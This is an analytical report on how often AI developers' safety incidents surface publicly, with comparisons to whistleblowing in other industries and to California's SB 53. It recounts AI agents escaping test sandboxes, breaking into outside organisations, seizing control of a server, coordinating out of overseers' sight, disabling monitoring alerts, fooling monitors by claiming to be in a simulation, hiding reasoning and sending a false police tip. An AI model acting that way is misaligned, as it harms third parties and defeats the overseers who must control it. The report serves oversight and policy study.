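Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can break into the computer systems of invented companies. In the three incidents it disclosed in July, Claude models got into the systems of real organisations instead. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security firm that built the tests, had left them with access without either company realising.

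The victims did not report the incidents either. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not detected the activity, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published. If Anthropic had not chosen to search its records, these incidents would probably still be unknown.

Anthropic first said that real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped it find the problem sooner. It later explained that it had such monitoring but had not set it up to watch for this situation, according to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who works on existential risk, commented, "It seems like they weren't even looking." His comment is harsh, since Anthropic did look in July, but it fairly describes the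 months before.

The false tip may have gone unnoticed for longer than two of the Claude break-ins, though it did less harm. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about a case. The message was marked as spam in the site's tip records, and nobody forwarded it to detectives (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). It contacted the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after the model sent the tip.

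The length of Anthropic's disclosure delays depends on when the company counts as having known about an incident. It published the three incidents six days after finding them. It found the January break-in in August and published it on 9 September, less than six weeks later. But the American rule on medical devices treats a maker as knowing anything in its possession. By that standard, Anthropic knew about the break-in in January, when the transcript was created, and took more than seven months to disclose it.

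The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report AI incidents begin only when a company knows of one. A developer that never reads its transcripts could therefore have little to report, like a chemical company that never tests its products.

### Anthropic's look-backs

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began its first review of past test runs. It found the three incidents the next day. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and the incidents involved six of them, or about one in 23,500.

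That search missed a fourth incident because the AI agents Anthropic used for it overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while collecting transcripts for an upcoming investigation of the incidents by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The transcripts showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

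Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity. It worked in two stages:

1. A first scan looked through all the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9 percent).
2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

This search found the four known incidents again, and no others of similar or worse severity.

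Finding all four again is encouraging but a weak test of the search. A search with an 80 percent chance of catching each serious incident would still find all four about 41 percent of the time (0.8^4). Anthropic also knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the search.

Anthropic's tests of some of its newer monitors on the three July incidents give another reason for caution when one AI model reviews another's transcripts. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught two of the incidents. They would have missed the one that worried the company most, because they treated the model's claim that it was in a simulation as true.

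The words "similar or worse severity" could also exclude many smaller incidents. Anthropic did not mention July's false tip in September. Either the search did not cover it, Anthropic had not yet recognised it, or Anthropic considered it less serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier, narrower scan of recent internal tests. The scan found faults in test environments that models had exploited, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

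Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of lesser incident, some of them on websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. The company had briefed the White House and notified each agency. It said the real-world impact was minimal, and withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request.

Anthropic also corrected its first explanation. In July it said that the models had mistaken real targets for simulated ones, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models. In September it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and that it should not have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs. Anthropic attributes the mistake partly to its wish to disclose quickly. The American rule for device makers eases this trade-off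 between speed and accuracy by allowing incomplete reports.

OpenAI also reviewed logs from earlier in 2026 with outside experts and found more cases in which agents had got out of their test environments. CTech, citing Reuters, reported at the end of July that these cases were limited in scope and that none of the agents were believed to have left OpenAI's own network. That assessment can only have applied to the cases found by then. An agent had breached the Australian portal in June, and the public did not hear of it until September.

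Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had published its three incidents, a British government institute had reported more, and OpenAI had disclosed another that Irregular had found. Meta followed later in August. Something similar happened in Japan, where one engine maker's admission led three others to find falsified records. Anthropic's ordinary monitoring had caught none of its four incidents before these disclosures began. This suggests that routine detection was poor, although four cases are too few for a useful estimate.

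### Warnings that were not escalated

Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared server, and saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the server in the same way. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

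Another alert came on 5 July, after the server stopped working. This time, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline that day and reported the flaw to the software's maker the next day. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the public internet again. They broke into Hugging Face starting on 11 July.

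| Starting point | Days until OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July |
|---|---|
| Team sees unapproved internet access, about 26 May | 56 |
| Alert about activity on the research network, 27 June | 24 |
| Administrator-level takeover found, 5 July | 16 |
| Evidence of a link to Hugging Face, 20 July | 1 |

One day is the right figure for the delay in disclosing the break-in, because nobody could have known about it in May, but 56 days is more accurate for the broader hazard of agents leaving the environment meant to contain them. The longer delay mattered because outsiders could not press for a halt, and a halt in late June might have prevented the break-in two weeks later.

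Each group at OpenAI had only part of the information. The same was true at Boeing, where the 737 MAX's chief project engineer had not heard about the simulator test in which a pilot responded slowly. If a regulator had asked OpenAI's incident leaders on 6 July whether agents were coordinating with one another, they might have given a wrong answer that they believed was true.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* described the missed signals the day OpenAI published them. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of them could have led it to respond earlier. It had asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public account of the May and June warnings therefore rests on OpenAI's own report. The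 company deserves credit for including them, since they made it look worse.

Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that in September OpenAI introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally. The company had already promised to centralise its incident response.

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the break-in publicly, on 16 July. Reuters reported that OpenAI learned of the break-in only after Hugging Face had contained it, contacted the FBI and announced it. OpenAI said that the Reuters account contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. In OpenAI's own chronology, which has the same order of events, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer and linked the break-in to its agents three days later.

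### Incidents a company kept to itself

The clearest case of a developer knowing about an incident and not disclosing it dates from early 2023, when a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and stole details about the design of its technology. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or law enforcement, as Metz (2024) reported in the *New York Times* article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public found out fifteen months later because two people familiar with the incident spoke to the newspaper.

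Hundreds of employees may have heard about the theft at that staff meeting, so the case is also a counterexample to the idea that widely shared secrets soon get out.

The Australian case is harder to classify. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government learned of the breach from OpenAI in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI waited at least two months to tell the government if its staff noticed the breach in June, but may have told it within days if they found the breach while searching old records in September.

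In October, OpenAI published two incidents that it rated "critical". *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. Here too, it is unclear how much of the delay came before discovery and how much came after. The distinction matters because better monitoring is the remedy for slow discovery, whereas a company that delays disclosure after discovering a problem needs deadlines or penalties. Outsiders can tell which kind of delay occurred only if the company publishes the date an employee first saw the problem.

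Some delay in disclosure can be reasonable even when a company knows about an incident. OpenAI told the maker of the server software about the flaw within a day of finding the takeover. Publishing the details before a fix existed could have helped criminals attack other companies that used the same software. That risk is a reason to withhold the technical details, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that agents had taken over the server.

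### Tens of thousands of episodes and 19 published cases

The published incidents are a small part of those the companies are investigating. On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had acted in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources said that these included attempts to get around safety restrictions and avoid monitoring, both in internal tests and in the real world. Many had not become public, and the total could grow.

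By then, OpenAI had started to publish cases voluntarily. The six it released on 16 September were the first under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most from May or June.

It is tempting to divide 19 by 20,000, the smallest number that "tens of thousands" could mean, and conclude that about 0.1 percent of incidents surface. That figure would be meaningless for several reasons:

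- The 19 cases are OpenAI's alone, while the larger number also covers Anthropic and outside researchers.
- Many of the episodes were minor or unsuccessful, and most are not known to have caused harm outside the company.
- Some came from tests in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave.
- The companies were still investigating, so some episodes had barely had time to surface.

Anthropic's document on its Claude Opus 5.5 model shows how tests can produce large numbers of escape attempts. Mills reports that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs where Anthropic had made escaping the only way to complete the task. At that rate, 20,000 attempts would take about 1.3 million runs, and companies do hundreds of thousands or more. If a test like this yields no attempts, it might just be badly designed. Anthropic disclosed all of the attempts in a single line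 by publishing the rate, without describing any of them.

The companies and their testers also count in different units. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave two models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that the models took 19 actions to try to compromise real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and an OpenAI model took two. These 19 actions are separate from OpenAI's 19 cases. The institute's researchers linked all of the actions to a few connected behaviours.

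Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts runs rather than actions, and finds that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43. The same events can therefore be counted as 17 actions, nine runs or one incident. The Hugging Face break-in, which involved hundreds of agents, could likewise add either one or several hundred to a total.

Calculating a surfacing rate would require a count of the separate, serious episodes that each company knew about by a given date. Suppose that all 20,000 episodes were OpenAI's and that its 19 cases were all serious. If one episode in a hundred was both serious and separate from the rest, 19 of 200 would have surfaced, or 9.5 percent. If one in a thousand was, 19 of 20 would have surfaced, or 95 percent. Nobody outside the companies knows which of these proportions is closer to the true one.

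Mills's report is still evidence that the public sees few of the episodes the companies examine. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked", and called the Hugging Face break-in the most severe incident the company had seen. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training of its most capable models until it had additional safeguards. Some people at OpenAI expect future disclosures to be less serious, but other executives and researchers told Mills they doubted that companies could prevent all such behaviour.

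### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Employees exposed few of these incidents. People who spoke to a journalist revealed the forum theft, but victims, outside testers or the companies themselves revealed most of the 2026 incidents. Employees have more often warned about how their companies handle risk in general.

Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or disclose that the promise existed. Piper (2024) revealed in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, left without signing, although he expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

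Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not enforce the promises. The threat could have discouraged employees from speaking even if OpenAI never carried it out, because they had no way to know that it wouldn't. It also applied to departing employees, who are the best placed to talk. Frances Haugen gave Facebook's research to the press as she left the company, and Ed Pierson took his warnings about Boeing's factory outside the company after he retired.

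In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. They argued that AI companies hold a great deal of information about risks that they have little obligation to share, and that ordinary whistleblower protections do not cover risks that are still legal. They asked the companies to:

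- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
- refrain from retaliating against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate is important, and pointed to its anonymous hotline. The hotline meets only part of the second request, since it does not take concerns to anyone outside the company.

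### Employees who spoke out in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, published a statement on X in early September 2026. The Next Web reports that he left Anthropic saying that the industry had put competition ahead of safety. Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026) reports that he told New York City Council on 5 October that companies were "being extremely reckless given the stakes" and that leading companies do not know how to stop AI systems from pursuing goals their developers did not give them.

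Anthropic had already published Coxon's central technical point in September, when it wrote that finding a model's most worrying behaviour before release remained difficult and that safety work needed to mature faster than models' abilities advanced. Coxon added an insider's judgment that the companies were taking unreasonable risks, which a company is much less likely to publish about itself. Haugen's documents, by contrast, gave outsiders findings they had not seen.

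More insiders spoke anonymously in November. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

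OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow model releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also said the company had delayed a recent model's training to improve security.

More than two dozen sources is a large number, given how rarely employees in the surveys took a problem to journalists. But it does not show how common these fears are at the AI companies. Mills's sources may have been describing the same few arguments, and some may not be employees. Some of their concerns were already public. Anthropic's head of alignment research had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

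Outsiders can do little to check an anonymous warning about an unreleased model, because only the developer has the model and its test records. The sources said some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write misleading accounts of it for human monitors. If so, a regulator would need the test results to judge how serious the problem is, and the employees who have seen them may not be free to share them.

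## What share surfaces, how late, and how far the figures carry over to AI

The table below lists the eight bodies of evidence. The percentages have different denominators, so the last column gives the kind of evidence behind each row.

| Setting | What stayed inside | How researchers counted | Share that surfaced | Delay | Main route out | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee surveys | Misconduct of all kinds | Asked employees | About 12% of observers reported outside | Not measured | Supervisor first, rarely an outsider | Rate, but of people |
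| Accounting fraud | Fraud at large listed companies | Compared Arthur Andersen's former clients with other companies | At most about 33% | About 20 months on average | Employees, media, industry regulators | Rate |
| Chemicals | Health studies | Amnesty for late reports | Roughly 10–30% | 6 weeks to nearly 20 years at DuPont | Amnesty, lawsuit | Rough rate |
| Drugs and devices | Reports of patient harm and malfunctions | Dates on reports that FDA received | Unknown | Over 180 days for 2.5% of drug reports and 10.8% of dated device reports | Company disclosure, sometimes after an inspection | Delay only |
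| Boeing | Concerns about the 737 MAX | Congress obtained internal records | Unknown | About 9 months to 7 years | Crashes, then Congress | Single history |
| Aerospace suppliers | Falsified test results | Investigators dated the schemes | Unknown | 19 to 40 years or more | Customer, audit, successor, employee | Delay only, exposed cases |
| Technology companies | Data breaches, a crash, research on users | Disclosure dates, staff survey, documents | Perhaps 70% of breaches, otherwise unknown | Median 37 days for breaches, up to about 2½ years for research | Company disclosure, new management, departing employee | Delays and single histories |
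| Frontier AI developers | Incidents with AI agents, a theft | Companies searched their own records | Unknown | 1 day to 15 months after the company knew | Victims, testers, the companies | Single histories |

Only accounting fraud and chemicals give a usable estimate of the share of problems that become known outside the firm. The survey figure is a share of people rather than problems, and the 70 percent for breaches comes from unverified answers. An average of the column would be meaningless because it would mix shares of people, frauds and studies.

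The two usable rates come from finance researchers and EPA, who used very different methods but both found that well under half of the problems came out in the ordinary way. The fraud estimate covers all fraud that exists, while the chemical estimate covers studies that companies already had on file.

### Patterns across the cases

Employees usually raise a problem with their own managers first. Most survey respondents did so, as did the laboratory staff at Sapa and Ed Pierson at Boeing. The same seems to hold for AI. *New AIWI Resource*, from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, reviews six cases involving publicly named whistleblowers. All six tried internal channels before going outside. One was Shane Jones, who warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft kept the product on the market, but some of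 its safety features have since changed.

Famous whistleblowers are more likely than most to report outside their organization. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. Half of these people made their first report to an outsider, and at least 83 percent had gone outside by their last report. In the Ethics Resource Center's survey, 3 percent made their first report to an outsider. The difference is most likely due to selection bias, since a concern that a manager resolves quietly never reaches a list of notable cases.

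Old hazards tend to come out together after an outside shock. This happened with Andersen's clients after Enron collapsed, and with Boeing after the door-plug accident. *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (Nakayama, 2005) describes a smaller example. After EPA brought its first complaint over PFOA in July 2004, DuPont sent the agency 41 boxes of documents. EPA had already seen most of the contents, but not the three late rat studies. That December, DuPont also handed over blood tests from 2002 on ten people who lived near its plant.

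Disclosures arrive in bursts, so a count from a quiet year understates how many safety concerns firms know about. The AI incidents disclosed after July 2026 look like another burst, although the companies may also have been running more agents by then, which would have produced more incidents.

A few firms often account for much of the delay. Three device makers filed more than half of the late device reports. In at least two-thirds of Beri and Baker's cases, the organisation had faced a whistleblower before. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the median organisation had about 38,000 employees and would probably have several whistleblowers over the years whatever its culture. For AI, this concentration means that an industry average would be of little use. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a policy change at one could greatly alter the total.

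The cases differ most in how long the delays last, which seems to depend mainly on whether an outsider can find the hazard without the firm's help. A thief knows about a data breach, and Hugging Face itself detected the break-in by OpenAI's agents. By contrast, nobody outside Kobe Steel could see that a certificate was false. A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee speed, as DuPont's handling of its placenta data showed.

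Beri and Baker's cases fall in between. Among the 19 cases with ongoing wrongdoing and a known end date, the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years and a mean of about seven. Two cases, of 26 and 38 years, raised the mean.

### Why more might surface at AI developers

In the 2010 survey of federal employees, the most common worry about reporting was not having enough proof. AI developers' detailed logs often remove that obstacle, because someone at the company can point to a transcript of exactly what a model did. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a legal paper, points out that trade secrecy and the opacity of AI systems keep evidence from outsiders, and that whistleblowing has worked particularly well where one side holds most of the information.

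Logs help only while they exist and while employees can get at them, and Meta allegedly ordered the deletion of some of its research.

AI researchers are also in demand, so losing a job should frighten them less. The Ethics Resource Center found that 78 percent of employees whose finances had become more secure over two years reported the misconduct they saw, compared with 57 percent of those whose finances had become less secure. Among employees who felt they had influence at work, 76 percent reported it, compared with 52 percent of those who did not.

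But in the same survey, 57 percent of employees who planned to leave within two years reported misconduct, compared with 70 percent of those who planned to stay for at least three. Someone who can easily find another job may take it and say nothing. People who leave sometimes speak more freely, though, as Frances Haugen and Jacob Coxon did. The survey can't show which effect is stronger at AI companies, because it covers ordinary workplaces where few people have offers from a direct competitor.

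Press interest is a better reason to expect more disclosure. Dyck and colleagues repeated their fraud calculation for companies with assets below $750 million. For frauds that led to shareholder lawsuits, the detection likelihood was 0.29 at these smaller companies and 0.47 at the large ones. They attribute the gap to lawyers having less to gain from suing a small company. For restated accounts, detection was slightly more likely at smaller companies than at large ones (0.42 compared with 0.34), so size alone does not explain the gap. Detection seems to depend on whether an outsider profits from exposing the problem. Journalists and lawyers have plenty to gain from a scandal at OpenAI or Anthropic, and less from one at an obscure developer.

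The companies have also made it somewhat easier to raise concerns. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its non-disclosure agreements. In January 2026, it published a revised version that covers concerns about AI safety as well as breaches of law or company policy (OpenAI, 2026).

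### Why less might surface

An internal whistleblowing policy does little for employees who don't know it exists. In a survey of staff at frontier AI developers by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, most respondents did not know whether their company had one, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast page about the group. Respondents may not be typical of their colleagues. Still, *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for developers to publish their policies, quotes one insider who found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures and another who expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Laws against dismissal would not easily cover such consequences.

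The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements showed that the money at stake is unusually large. Beri and Baker argue that whistleblowers risk more in AI than elsewhere because careers there are so lucrative, and because the industry is small enough that they could lose friends as well as work. They cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

That example could support the opposite conclusion, since a company desperate for researchers might hire one who had embarrassed a rival. It depends on whether employers see a public critic as a risk. Beri and Baker found that whistleblowing damaged careers in 43 to 57 percent of their cases and had little or no effect in 23 to 40 percent. They give ranges because some outcomes were unclear. None of these figures comes from a labour market like the one for AI researchers, so the effect of high pay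 is uncertain. The effect of equity that a company can take back is clearer, because the employee loses it whatever other employers think.

Judging the evidence is a harder problem. About half of the insiders surveyed by the AI Whistleblower Initiative were not confident that they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. An engineer can compare the result of a strength test with a specification, but there is no agreed specification for how often a model may mislead its testers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that one American law protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but that such a danger may be difficult to prove when experts disagree about the risks of AI. Employees of private companies also generally have weaker protection than public employees, as *The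 California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, and private companies build most of the large models.

Outsiders would struggle even more, especially with unreleased models, which they cannot run and which may have no victims to complain. In this respect, an unreleased model that deceives its testers resembles Kobe Steel's metal more than a stolen database.

An AI agent can cause an incident that no person notices, like the break-ins that Anthropic later found in its records. Such incidents don't change the share of internal concerns that reach regulators or the public, but they do mean the public learns less.

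These considerations suggest that disclosure rates will differ by hazard. When an agent damages somebody else's system, the victim, the logs and the press all make disclosure more likely than in most of the older industries. When staff find a dangerous tendency in an unreleased model, disclosure depends almost entirely on the company or on an employee with a lot to lose. The chemical industry is probably the better guide for the second case, though its rate may be too high because chemical companies had a legal duty to report preliminary findings.

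### A combined estimate

Multiplying the steps between noticing a hazard and disclosing it gives a rough range. Let *r* be the probability that someone raises the hazard inside the firm, *d* the probability that the firm then discloses it, and *w* the probability that an employee takes it outside if the firm does not. The surfacing rate is

*r* × [1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *w*)].

The formula leaves out employees who report a problem outside the company without telling their employer, but the Ethics Resource Center found that only 2 percent of those who report a problem do this.

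| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone raises it inside (*r*) | 52%: survey, listed behaviours | 65%: survey, general question | 96%: three independent witnesses at 65% each |
| The firm discloses it (*d*) | 11%: chemicals, if every audit submission was reportable | 27%: chemicals, if 32% of them were | 70%: data breaches |
| If not, an employee takes it outside (*w*) | 3.5%: Boeing in 2023 | 18%: survey, all who reported | 30%: survey, those who distrusted senior management |
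| Surfacing rate | 7% | 26% | 76% |

In the middle column, the chance that a hazard reaches regulators or the public after someone raises it is 1 − (0.73 × 0.82), or 40 percent. Multiplying this by 65 percent gives 26 percent.

The range is very wide, and it is not a confidence interval. Each input comes from conditions different from those at an AI developer. The chemical figures fit the second step fairly well, because companies had usually paid for the studies, so management already had them. The Boeing figure is much less certain, and the true share could have been several times higher. The 70 percent for data breaches reflects laws that require companies to tell their customers, and most AI hazards are not covered by an equivalent law. The high estimate also requires several favourable conditions to hold at once.

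The steps may not be independent either. A company that ignores internal warnings may also frighten its staff out of taking them outside the company, which would lower the rate. The survey suggests the opposite, since employees who distrusted senior management took concerns outside about twice as often as those who trusted it.

Company disclosure has the largest effect on the result. Raising *d* alone from its middle value to its high one increases the surfacing rate from 26 to 49 percent. Doing the same for *r* gives 39 percent, and for *w* only 32 percent. On these figures, encouraging whistleblowers would achieve less than persuading or forcing companies to disclose what their staff have already told them.

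A rate between the middle and high estimates seems reasonable for an incident in which an AI agent harms an outsider. The low to middle part of the range is more plausible for a hazard in an unreleased model. Neither rate accounts for a time limit. The chemical companies had up to fourteen years to report, so the share that surfaces within one year would be lower.

The estimate also covers only hazards that someone has noticed. Hospitals had captured only 35 percent of the harm events that investigators asked about. If AI developers noticed the same proportion of their incidents, the share of all incidents that surface would fall to about 3 percent in the low case, 9 percent in the middle case and 27 percent in the high case.

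### What silence shows

The absence of warnings from inside a company is stronger evidence that its models are safe if a warning would have been likely had there been a problem.

If 100 AI developers each have a 30 percent chance of having a serious hazard, on average 30 have one and 70 don't. If one in three hazards surfaces, the public hears about 10 of the 30 and hears nothing about the other 20 or the 70 developers with no hazard. Of those 90 developers, 20 have a serious hazard, which is 22 percent. Hearing nothing about a developer therefore lowers the probability that it has a serious hazard only from 30 to 22 percent.

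In general, if *p* is the probability before the silence and *s* is the chance that the hazard would have surfaced by now, the new probability is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)].

| Chance that a serious hazard would have surfaced | Probability of a hazard after hearing nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28% |
| 33% | 22% |
| 80% | 8% |

If 10 percent of concerns surface, silence provides almost no evidence. At 80 percent, silence is informative, but that rate is slightly above even the high estimate. For silence to lower the probability from 30 to 5 percent, the rate would have to be about 88 percent.

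The calculation requires the share of all hazards that surface, counting in the total those nobody at the company has noticed. With the middle estimate and the hospitals' rate of noticing, that share is about 9 percent, so the absence of any reported concern would lower the probability that a hazard exists from 30 to only 28 percent.

A short silence is weaker evidence of safety than a long one. Suppose a third of hazards surface within five years, at a steady yearly rate. About 8 percent would then surface in the first year, and a year without bad news would again leave the probability at 28 percent. AI companies replace their models so often that a hazard could matter, and then disappear with the model, before most of the delay had passed.

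False alarms make silence slightly weaker evidence of safety. If one in ten developers with no serious hazard still produced a public warning, 63 of the 70 would be silent, and the probability of a serious hazard after hearing nothing would be 24 percent instead of 22. A warning would be much more informative, because 10 of the 17 developers that produced one, or 59 percent, would have a serious hazard.

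## Reporting duties and whistleblower protection for AI developers

In the combined estimate, company disclosure had a larger effect than whistleblowing on how often safety concerns reached regulators or the public. Legislators have begun to require disclosure from AI developers, but the rules are new and mostly concern disasters. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The European Union has had duties for developers of the most capable models since August 2025. Several proposals were still competing in the US Congress in September 2026.

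### What California developers must report

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or has started to. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

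- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

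A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. It can amend its report later. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The state could learn about dangerous unreleased models from these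 summaries before anything goes wrong, although each developer decides how to assess the risk.

Little of this information reaches the public. The incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt from California's public records law, because the legislature found that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals. Large developers do publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a model, a summary of its risk assessments.

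The law's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the fines do not apply to them.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. There were no known deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion.

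The law excludes safety tests only for the fourth kind of incident, and only if they were designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED says the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that test measured hacking ability. A lawyer could therefore argue that the break-in qualified, though they would have to show both that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

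A later case fits the fourth kind better. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents in ordinary use inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. Whether the law required a report still depends on whether the agents used deception and how much they raised catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge both. At Novo Nordisk and Philips, similar judgments kept reports from the regulator.

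OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53 in August 2026, eighteen days after Hugging Face's chief executive called for compulsory disclosure of such hacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in but not agents that only took over OpenAI's own servers.

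Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, welcomed the request but found it "a little funny" that OpenAI called itself a supporter of the law, which it had not backed until the governor signed it. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that less than a year earlier some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

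### Which employees SB 53 protects

SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a problem, or to use a contract to prevent the report. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
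- The developer has violated SB 53.

The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists. That omission probably has little effect, since, according to the surveys, hardly anyone takes a problem to the press.

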